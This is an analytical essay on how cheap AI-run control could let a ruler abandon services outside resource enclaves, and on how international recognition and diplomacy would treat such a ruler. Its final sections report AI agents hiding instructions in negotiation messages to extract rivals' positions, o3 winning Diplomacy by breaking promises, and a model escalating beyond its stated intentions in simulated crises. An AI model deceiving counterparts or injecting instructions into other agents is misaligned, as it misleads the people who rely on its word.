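Obiang has ruled for more than four decades, which suggests that neglecting services doesn't quickly bring a ruler down. But the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* (2026) reports that falling oil and gas output is again straining public finances, and the country has few healthy, educated workers to build another industry.

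### Serve, guard or ignore

In *Territorial Politics and the Reach of the State*, Boone (2012) describes a common view among economists and geographers that a rational ruler leaves a region alone if it is remote, has few people and little to exploit, and poses no threat. She thinks uneven government is often a deliberate choice rather than a sign of state failure.

The ruler serves a district if the income it yields plus the danger he avoids by serving it exceeds the cost. Otherwise he guards against it or ignores it.

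Let Y be the extra income he gets by serving the district, D the yearly damage he can expect from it if he does nothing, S the cost of serving it and G the cost of guarding against it. Ore that machines can dig without the residents doesn't count towards Y. If services and guards would each remove the danger completely, then compared with ignoring the district,

serving gains him Y + D − S

guarding gains him D − G

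The rule needs one correction. Services may be worth more than they cost, but guards may avoid the same danger for less. If he has to do something about the danger, he prefers services only when

Y > S − G

D no longer appears, so making the district more dangerous won't persuade the ruler to serve it. Cheap guards can therefore end services that a ruler had provided out of fear, like those in Oman.

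Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars a year:

| District today | Extra income (Y) | Danger (D) | Cost of serving (S) | Cost of guarding (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining district | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Farming province | 100 | 5 | 90 | 50 |
| Distant city | 60 | 150 | 180 | 140 |

The next table compares two cases in which AI cuts the income from people to a tenth of today's level and the cost of guarding to a fifth. Services cost half as much as today in one case and a tenth as much in the other.

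| | Today | AI, services at half cost | AI, services at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining district | Serve (gains 240; guarding 60) | Guard (gains 92; serving 90) | Serve (gains 114; guarding 92) |
| Farming province | Serve (gains 15; guarding loses 45) | Ignore (serving loses 30; guarding loses 5) | Serve (gains 6; guarding loses 5) |
| Distant city | Serve (gains 30; guarding 10) | Guard (gains 122; serving 66) | Serve (gains 138; guarding 122) |

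In the middle column, all three places lose their services. The miners lose theirs because machines do most of the digging, which is roughly the difference between Zambia's copper towns and Malongo. In the last column, services are so cheap that the ruler provides them everywhere, even though he gains very little from the people.

AI may well make control cheap before it makes public services cheap. Watching a district takes mostly cameras, drones and software, while a clinic also needs drugs, clean water and a person or machine that can set a broken arm. If services became cheap later, the ruler could decide to restore them to an abandoned province, but he would have to start again without its roads or trained people, and the remaining residents would have good reason to distrust him.

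### What can come back from a neglected province

Guards can't stop most diseases, though the example assumes they can stop any danger. In 2014 Ebola overwhelmed Liberia's health system, which had never recovered from decades of misrule and war despite a great deal of aid. A Liberian diplomat then carried the virus to Nigeria. The Nigerian government had a poor reputation for efficiency and honesty, but its health service still worked, and according to Reno it held the outbreak to nineteen confirmed cases. Health workers did this by finding and repeatedly visiting nearly 900 people who might have caught the virus.

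Suppose the farming province has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting an epidemic that would cost the ruler $2 billion, and that only working clinics would catch it in time. This adds $40 million to the yearly danger. In the middle column, serving the province would then gain him $10 million instead of losing him $30 million. But a ruler who had closed the clinics might not learn of an outbreak until it reached his technicians. He could test river water and have drones look for new graves, or he could seal the enclave. Sealing it becomes easier as robots replace the people inside, because robots can't be infected.

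Armed groups are a more familiar danger. During Angola's civil war, the government funded itself with offshore oil while the rebel movement UNITA held diamond fields inland. The campaign group Global Witness estimated that UNITA earned about $3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998. The government kept its oil and eventually won, but the war lasted 27 years. Abandoning a province is much safer for a ruler if it has no resources that others can extract and sell.

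Sierra Leone's president Siaka Stevens, who feared his own army, let politicians run armed gangs in the diamond fields. Reno writes that by the early 1980s these paramilitaries outnumbered the army four to one. They helped Stevens put down a rebellion in 1982, but the country fell into civil war in 1991. In Reno's account, armed groups in collapsed states often fight over trade and smuggling networks more than over territory, and many of their leaders are former ministers or business partners of the old president. A ruler with automated force wouldn't need to arm such people himself, but smugglers could still buy weapons and drones with what they earned in the areas he had abandoned.

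An enclave also extends beyond its fence. The pipeline that carries Chad's oil to the coast of Cameroon is about 1,070 kilometres long. *Seeing like an oil company's CHM programme* (MacEachern, 2010) describes the project as a patchwork of protected camps and rights-of-way through one of the world's poorest countries. At 60 kilometres an hour, about 18 drones in the air could pass each point on the pipeline once an hour on average. If each spent two hours recharging for every hour of flight, the ruler would need 54 drones. This patrol would be cheap, but a saboteur with explosives needs only a few minutes, and even if a drone detected the blast, a crew would still have to go out and repair the pipeline.

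In Nigeria's Niger Delta, militants who attacked pipelines and kidnapped workers cut the country's oil output by roughly a quarter in 2006. Three years later the government offered them an amnesty with monthly payments. In Libya in 2019, gunmen seized a control station on the pipeline that supplies Tripoli and shut off water to much of the city. A ruler could make his enclave safer by storing water, laying spare cables and putting the data centre beside the port, but each measure adds to what he has to build and guard.

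### How people manage without a state

People in ungoverned areas often set up their own institutions. In 1993, two years after Somalia's central government collapsed, clan elders in the north-west met for months in the town of Borama to settle local conflicts and choose a president. Their government in Somaliland has since run police, courts, a currency and contested elections. The process depended heavily on elders who already had authority, so other abandoned regions might not be able to do the same.

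In a 2007 article, the economist Peter Leeson compared Somalia as a whole before and after the state collapsed. He found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality. But Siad Barre's last years are a very low baseline, and money from Somalis abroad, foreign aid and medical progress probably account for part of the improvement. The comparison supports the claim that a predatory state can be worse than no state more strongly than the claim that people don't need one.

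In much of southern and central Somalia, the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab provides a harsher form of order. An International Crisis Group analyst quoted in Africa Defense Forum (2025), a US military magazine, says the group's courts rely on brutal force but have served some people better than the government's courts. Armed groups elsewhere in Africa also collect taxes and provide social services where the state doesn't.

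Charities may also do the state's work. Ferguson describes a kind of government by aid organisations in the parts of Africa that investors skip. This would suit an enclave ruler, who could let foreign donors pay for clinics that made epidemics less likely to reach him.

Residents may also take their demands to the enclave. In October 2014, protesters gathered outside a heavily guarded oil camp in Turkana, a remote county in northern Kenya, and demanded more jobs and a share of the benefits. Enns and Bersaglio (2015) argue that people there had begun to claim their rights from oil companies instead of the state. A ruler's automated mine would offer few jobs, but he might find it cheaper to supply the nearest villages with water and power than to fight them.

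Unless the ruler could keep AI out of the hinterland, residents could use it too. A village with a solar panel and a capable model might get decent medical advice and schooling without him, though it would still have to find the medicines. Local militias could use AI to plan attacks. The ruler would struggle to keep AI to himself, as rulers did with writing in Mann's history.

### Controlling a country or denying it to others

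A ruler with enough armed drones could stop anyone from gathering tanks, building an airfield or opening an arms factory in the provinces he had abandoned. That would deny the land to a rival army but wouldn't let him govern it. If he ordered a vaccination campaign there, nobody would carry it out, and he might not even know how many children needed vaccines. The long-range military power Mann describes is limited in the same way, because it can get tribute and outward submission but little else.

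Even denial works better against some rivals than others. The United States has carried out air strikes on al-Shabaab for more than a decade, many of them with drones, and the group still runs courts and collects taxes. These activities are hard to stop from the air because a court can meet under a tree and a trader can pay tax by mobile phone. A ruler with far more drones and less concern for civilians could do more damage to such a group, for example by threatening everyone who used its courts. But he would then need to watch every village and decide how people should settle their disputes instead, which would bring him back to governing.

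A ruler could also remove the people. In Sudan, paramilitaries drove residents off oil-bearing land, and, according to Ferguson, the authorities then advertised the concessions as "uninhabited". Removing people would secure a mine more completely than any fence. But a ruler would be very unlikely to do this across a whole country that he was neglecting in order to save money, because many of the expelled people would probably go to the city he was already paying to guard against.

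He would therefore control the enclaves and keep large armies out of the rest of the country. Other governments might still treat him as the ruler of the whole country, but a farmer outside the enclaves would take a boundary dispute to whoever ran the nearest court.

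## Diplomacy and recognition by other states

A ruler who governs only a few enclaves can still sign treaties and borrow money in the whole country's name if other governments recognise him, meaning they accept that he speaks for it. Governments can recognise a territory as a state, or a group as the government of an existing state. Nobody doubts that Afghanistan is a state, but few governments have formally accepted the Taliban as its government. In Somaliland there is much less doubt about who governs, and the dispute is over whether it is a state.

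A ruler who took over an existing country would only need other governments to accept him as its ruler, because a state survives a change of government. A state can even survive without a working central government, as Somalia did for most of the 1990s while remaining a member of the United Nations. A ruler who broke away with one rich province would have to persuade other governments to accept both him and his new state.

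### The four Montevideo criteria

The usual definition of a state comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among countries in the Americas. A state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under another article, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states.

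That article expresses the declaratory theory, in which a territory becomes a state by meeting the criteria and recognition only acknowledges that it has. Under the rival constitutive theory, a territory becomes a state when other states recognise it. The constitutive theory doesn't settle whether a territory that 30 governments recognise and 160 don't is a state, because nobody has fixed how many are enough. Most lawyers now prefer the declaratory theory, but the constitutive theory is a better guide to whether other countries will accept a territory's passports.

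Lawyers have no settled view on a state whose only official is its ruler, because no such state has existed. The argument here therefore rests on the wording of the Montevideo Convention and on older cases. Such a state would seem to meet the convention's population and territory requirements easily. The ruler's subjects are a permanent population even if none of them works for him. The convention sets no minimum size, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, qualifies. Borders can be in dispute, as Israel's were when it joined the UN in 1949.

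The treaty doesn't define "government", and lawyers have mostly looked at whether authorities are effective rather than at who staffs them. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that Finland, which had left the Russian empire in 1917, had not fully become a state until its public authorities could assert themselves throughout the territory without foreign troops. An automated administration that registered births, paid pensions and enforced court rulings would probably pass this test, which doesn't mention human staff. The ruler would also remain legally answerable for what his machines did, because a head of state who uses machines is still acting for the state.

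Absolute monarchs have run states as their own property, and other governments treated those as states. This counts against the objection that a government is a set of offices that outlast their holders, while a man with obedient machines just owns equipment. Foreign governments would still have good reason to worry if everything stopped when he died.

If a foreign company or government could switch off the AI running a breakaway ruler's police and ministries, his state might resemble Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-east China in 1932. Most countries refused to recognise Manchukuo because Japanese officers and officials ran it in practice. Lawyers often read the fourth Montevideo criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, as requiring independence from foreign control. The ruler would therefore be more likely to fail the criteria because he relied on a single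 foreign supplier than because he had no staff.

### The Tinoco arbitration

The best-known ruling on whether controlling a country is enough to make a regime its government concerns Costa Rica. In January 1917 the secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army and navy to overthrow President Alfredo González. Tinoco then held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. He governed for two years without serious resistance. In 1919 his support collapsed, rebels invaded from the north, and in August he left for Europe. Costa Rica restored its old constitution, and in August 1920 its Congress cancelled the Tinoco government's contracts and some of its banknotes.

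The British-owned Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in the cancelled notes, and a British-owned oil company lost its right to explore half the country. Britain took up their claims, and Britain and Costa Rica agreed to let William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States and a former president, decide them. The United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) reprints his award.

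Britain's position was awkward because it had to argue that Tinoco's regime, which it had never recognised, had been Costa Rica's real government. Costa Rica denied this. Twenty governments had recognised the regime, including Spain, Brazil and the Vatican. The United States refused to recognise anyone who took power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy also withheld recognition.

Taft sided with Britain on this point. Tinoco's government had controlled the country and was "discharging its functions as a government usually does". The courts had sat, Congress had passed laws, and nobody else had claimed to govern. Costa Rica objected that Tinoco had broken the constitution of 1871, but Taft replied that every revolution breaks the old constitution. He accepted that a refusal to recognise a government is usually evidence that it lacks control, but reasoned that the evidence is weaker when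 other countries refuse because they object to how the government took power. Britain could still bring its claim despite its own earlier refusal, because Costa Rica had not relied on that refusal. The restored government therefore inherited the obligations that Tinoco's government had validly taken on.

Britain still lost most of what it wanted. The bank had paid out $200,000 as the regime was falling. Half went to Tinoco for his "approaching trip abroad", and half to his brother José Joaquín as four years' salary and expenses in advance for running the legation in Italy. Taft found that the bank must have known the brothers were taking the money for themselves, so the state did not owe it. José Joaquín was killed that August, and Costa Rica had since obtained a $100,000 mortgage on his estate, which Taft awarded to the bank. The oil contract failed because it limited the company's future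 taxes. Under Tinoco's own constitution, only the full Congress could approve such a limit, and just one chamber had done so.

The award is fairly good for lenders to a usurper, because a later government must repay money that the state used. But the lender has to show where the money went, which would have been hard in Zaire, where President Mobutu treated the central bank's money as his own. A ruler with an AI treasury could record exactly which loan paid for which power station, and a careful lender would insist on it. The oil company's mistake would be harder to make under a ruler with no constitution, but the only law the company could rely on would be his latest order.

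Taft's reasoning applies less well to a ruler who governs only an enclave. Tinoco administered his whole country, but a ruler who has abandoned most of his country might still have coercive control over the abandoned part while performing none of a government's functions there.

### Asking how a ruler took power

Taft treated the American refusal to recognise usurpers as a national policy, which other countries were free to reject. African governments have since adopted a similar policy as a common rule. The African Union's founding treaty, from 2000, bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from the Union's activities, and a 2007 charter forbids coup leaders to stand in the elections meant to restore civilian rule. Since 2020 the Union has suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among others.

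The African Union doesn't strictly enforce its rules on coups. General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in Gabon in August 2023 and won a presidential election in April 2025 with more than 90 per cent of the vote. The Union lifted Gabon's suspension before the end of that month, although its charter should have kept him off the ballot. Suspension is also much milder than withdrawing recognition, because other countries' embassies usually stay open.

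These rules work best against military coups. An elected president who spent five years replacing officials with obedient AI might never break any of them. The 2007 charter prohibits changing the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government, but the Union has rarely acted on this ban.

The UN does not recognise governments, but it must decide whose diplomats may sit in the General Assembly. A nine-country credentials committee advises it when two groups claim the same seat. When the Taliban first ruled Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001, the committee put off the decision and the overthrown government's ambassador stayed. It did the same after the Taliban returned in 2021, according to TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now*.

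In July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government, but diplomats appointed by the fallen republic, who have no authority in Kabul, still hold Afghanistan's UN seat. Their chief envoy, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, did not give the country's speech at the General Assembly in September 2026. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* reports that this was the sixth year in a row without one. According to Shorouk News' *انتخاب أفغانستان نائبا لرئيس الدورة الـ81 للجمعية العامة للأمم المتحدة*, the Assembly had elected Afghanistan one of its vice-presidents a few months earlier, so these diplomats also help to run it.

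Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, but that government's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, refused to leave his post. The army has since held an election that its opponents call a sham. In September 2026 the resulting government declared that the ambassador was occupying the post illegitimately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). That year's UN credentials committee included China, Russia and the United States, as the activist Khin Ohmar (2026) notes in *U Kyaw Moe Tun must remain Myanmar's Permanent Representative*. The UN let him keep the seat.

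In *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), Burma Campaign UK welcomes the General Assembly's decision as a public rejection of the army's leader. The decision may owe as much to the UN's habit of keeping the existing envoy when members disagree. The International Court of Justice, another UN body, let the army's representatives defend Myanmar against a charge of genocide, even though the General Assembly seated an opponent of the army. In November 2026 the court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

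### What recognition brings a ruler

Recognition as head of state normally protects a serving ruler from trial in another country's courts, but not from capture by its troops. Those courts may try him if their government doesn't recognise him. After American troops seized Panama's military ruler Manuel Noriega in 1990, US courts refused him head-of-state immunity, partly because the United States had never recognised him in that role.

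It also gives a ruler a vote at the United Nations, which he could sell as easily as any other ruler even if he had no civil service. Every member of the General Assembly has one vote, however small or badly run it is, and ten countries at a time hold temporary seats on the Security Council. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held one of those seats.

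Assets held abroad are the clearest example of what a ruler can lose without recognition by other states. Venezuela has about 31 tonnes of gold, worth around $4 billion, in the Bank of England's vaults. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition politician Juan Guaidó as interim president instead of Nicolás Maduro, whose re-election it had rejected. Maduro controlled the army, the ministries and the central bank's offices in Caracas, while Guaidó controlled almost nothing in the country. Each man had appointed a board for the central bank, and both boards sent instructions about the gold.

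The English courts had to decide which board had authority. The High Court favoured Guaidó in 2020, but the Court of Appeal overturned its ruling a few months later. In *"Maduro Board" v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held that recognition is a matter for the British government and that courts must accept its statements, which the court calls the "one voice principle". Venezuela's supreme court had declared Guaidó's appointments void. In 2023, the Court of Appeal refused to give effect to the Venezuelan court's judgments because of the same principle, as Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains.

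These rulings are compatible with Taft's, though they seem to contradict it. He was applying international law between two countries, and he agreed that a national court should follow its own government on recognition. A ruler in full control may therefore be able to bind his successors to a debt even if he cannot withdraw his own country's gold.

Venezuela's gold stayed at the Bank of England even after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Britain's foreign secretary told parliament that Britain would not recognise the new leadership, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. The United States recognised Rodríguez's government in March, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports. Earthquakes in June killed thousands of people, and Rodríguez asked for the gold to pay for rebuilding. She had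 more success with the International Monetary Fund, which resumed relations with Venezuela after seven years. That gave the country access to $346 million of its own reserves, according to Padinger (2026), in *Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold*.

In September 2026 London and Caracas announced that they would exchange ambassadors, but Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono* (2026) quotes Rodríguez still demanding the gold held in London at the end of October. A month later the ruling party said that a British official would visit soon to discuss it, according to Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026). Automated force would not have helped her, since the vault is in London. A ruler could keep his reserves at home, but he would still need foreign banks in order to pay for imported chips and parts.

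### Legal title and actual control

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), distinguished four kinds of sovereignty and showed that a state can have some without the others. The last two columns in the table are judgements.

| Kind of sovereignty | Meaning | Somaliland | A single ruler with obedient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| International legal | Other states recognise it | Very little | Inherited with an existing state, though governments may refuse to accept him |
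| Westphalian | No outside power directs its internal affairs | Considerable | Weak if one foreign supplier runs his AI |
| Domestic | Authorities inside the country are effective | Considerable, though it has lost ground in the east | Strong where his machines govern, weak where they only patrol |
| Interdependence | It controls what crosses its borders | Partial | Good for people and lorries, poor for software |

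Robert Jackson described states with legal title but little real government in *Quasi-States* (1990). Many colonies became independent with few trained officials and weak armies. In earlier centuries a stronger neighbour might have absorbed such a country, but after 1945 other governments agreed to respect its borders and its seat at the UN. Jackson called this legal freedom from interference negative sovereignty, and the ability to provide order and services positive sovereignty. Mobutu's Zaire had negative sovereignty, including a vote at the UN, but little positive sovereignty, and its unpaid soldiers robbed lorries.

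Negative sovereignty would make enclave rule much cheaper, because the recognised ruler would get some of the benefits of holding an abandoned province without paying to govern it. A foreign company that wanted to mine there would still need his signature, even if he had not sent an official there for ten years. A neighbour that occupied the province would be committing aggression.

Somaliland shows that a government can run its territory effectively and still gain little international standing without legal title. Somaliland became independent from Britain in June 1960, and 35 countries recognised it before it merged with Somalia five days later, according to allAfrica's *Somalia*. It declared independence again in 1991, but no UN member recognised its elected governments for more than three decades. During that time, it could not join the UN or borrow from the World Bank in its own name.

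Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025. The African Union, the Arab League and the European Union all objected, largely because they support Somalia's borders. *ANTICIPATION DEFICIT* (Idaan, 2026), an openly partisan account, reports that Israel and Somaliland have since exchanged ambassadors. According to *Israel Vote Clouds Somaliland Recognition* (Ncube, 2026), Israeli media reported fears in Somaliland in November 2026 that Israel might withdraw its recognition after an election, though unnamed Israelis denied it.

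Somaliland's location probably mattered more to Israel's decision to recognise it in 2025 than its institutions, which were not suddenly better than in 2015. It lies on the Gulf of Aden opposite Yemen, whose Houthi movement had been firing missiles at Israel. A single ruler with a useful port or a rare mineral might therefore find at least one government willing to recognise him, however he had come to power.

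### What AI could do for a foreign ministry

Recognition lets a ruler conduct diplomacy, but someone still has to do the work, and much of it is reading, writing and talking. Diplomats report on other countries, draft speeches and agreements, negotiate, and help citizens who have lost a passport or been imprisoned. US State Department staff already use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to draft, translate and summarise. AI could give a poor country expertise it has never had, such as specialist advice on fishing law for every meeting about fishing.

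The advice can vary a lot between AI systems. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested several language models on 400 invented foreign policy decisions. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and their answers also depended on which country they were advising. Newer models may do better, but a ruler with only one system would have trouble noticing its leanings.

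Negotiation has been tested more directly. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better overall and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share, much as with people. Some entrants also hid instructions in their messages to make rival agents reveal their position. A foreign ministry that relied on AI negotiators would have to guard against this, because a trick that worked on one would probably work on all of them.

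The MIT agents bargained over invented deals with clear scores. Real talks often begin without agreement on what they are about, and a delegation may need to learn, for example, that the other side's minister can't sign anything before her party conference. AI could gather some of this information from public sources. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in text chats suggests that it could also argue a case well, though their participants were members of the public rather than professionals following their government's instructions.

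Other experiments raise doubts about whether foreign governments would trust such negotiators. In June 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in pre-1914 Europe. OpenAI's o3 often won by making promises and breaking them. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did what it announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it announced as they rose. Games reward winning, so they may exaggerate how often AI would break its word under a ruler who ordered it to keep agreements, though a foreign government could not see those orders.

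Some of the work also needs a person. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the document that authorises a negotiator has to name "a person or persons". A head of state needs no such document, so the ruler could let AI negotiate every clause and then sign the treaty himself. For embassies, he could send one ambassador to several countries or hire foreign lawyers and lobbyists.

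The ruler would also have to spend time with other leaders, who might not accept a machine in his place. Calling the leaders of the other 192 UN members for half an hour each would take 96 hours, or six of his 16-hour days. He could manage that once a year, but not in the middle of a war.

### Whether other governments can trust his promises

A ruler whom nobody can constrain at home has trouble making credible promises to other states, as he does to investors, because he can break a treaty whenever it suits him. When a democratic leader signs a treaty, her parliament may have to approve it, courts may enforce it, and opponents can attack her for breaking it. Foreign diplomats can also follow the public debates to judge how much support the treaty has. With an unconstrained ruler, they can study only his past behaviour and what he chooses to tell them. At Munich in September 1938, Hitler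 promised that he had no more territorial demands in Europe, but his army occupied Prague less than six months later.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that autocrats who answered to a civilian elite, such as a party leadership, started about as few military disputes as democracies did, while autocrats without such a check started more. A ruler who had replaced his party with software would belong to the second group.

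A ruler without a parliament would also lose a bargaining advantage that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. A negotiator can refuse a concession by saying, truthfully, that her parliament would reject it. The ruler could not use this argument, because everyone would know he could concede anything he liked.

Constrained governments break agreements too. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 because voters had elected a president who opposed it. A ruler who expected to stay for thirty years might be steadier, and could build a reputation he had good reason to protect. That reputation would help more with yearly trade deals than with a pact that he could gain from breaking once, or that his heir might not honour.

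He could also offer a deposit. If breaking a border treaty would gain him $3 billion, he might place $4 billion of gold in a third country and agree to forfeit it if he attacked. His promise would then be credible, unless he came to want the territory for reasons other than money. But he would have to trust the country holding the gold, and Maduro's experience might deter him.

Because his drones obey their instructions, the ruler could also order them to stay 50 kilometres from the border and let foreign inspectors read those instructions. He could change them after the inspectors left, so the inspectors would need permanent access. They might then learn how to disable the machines that keep him in power, which would give him a strong reason to refuse.
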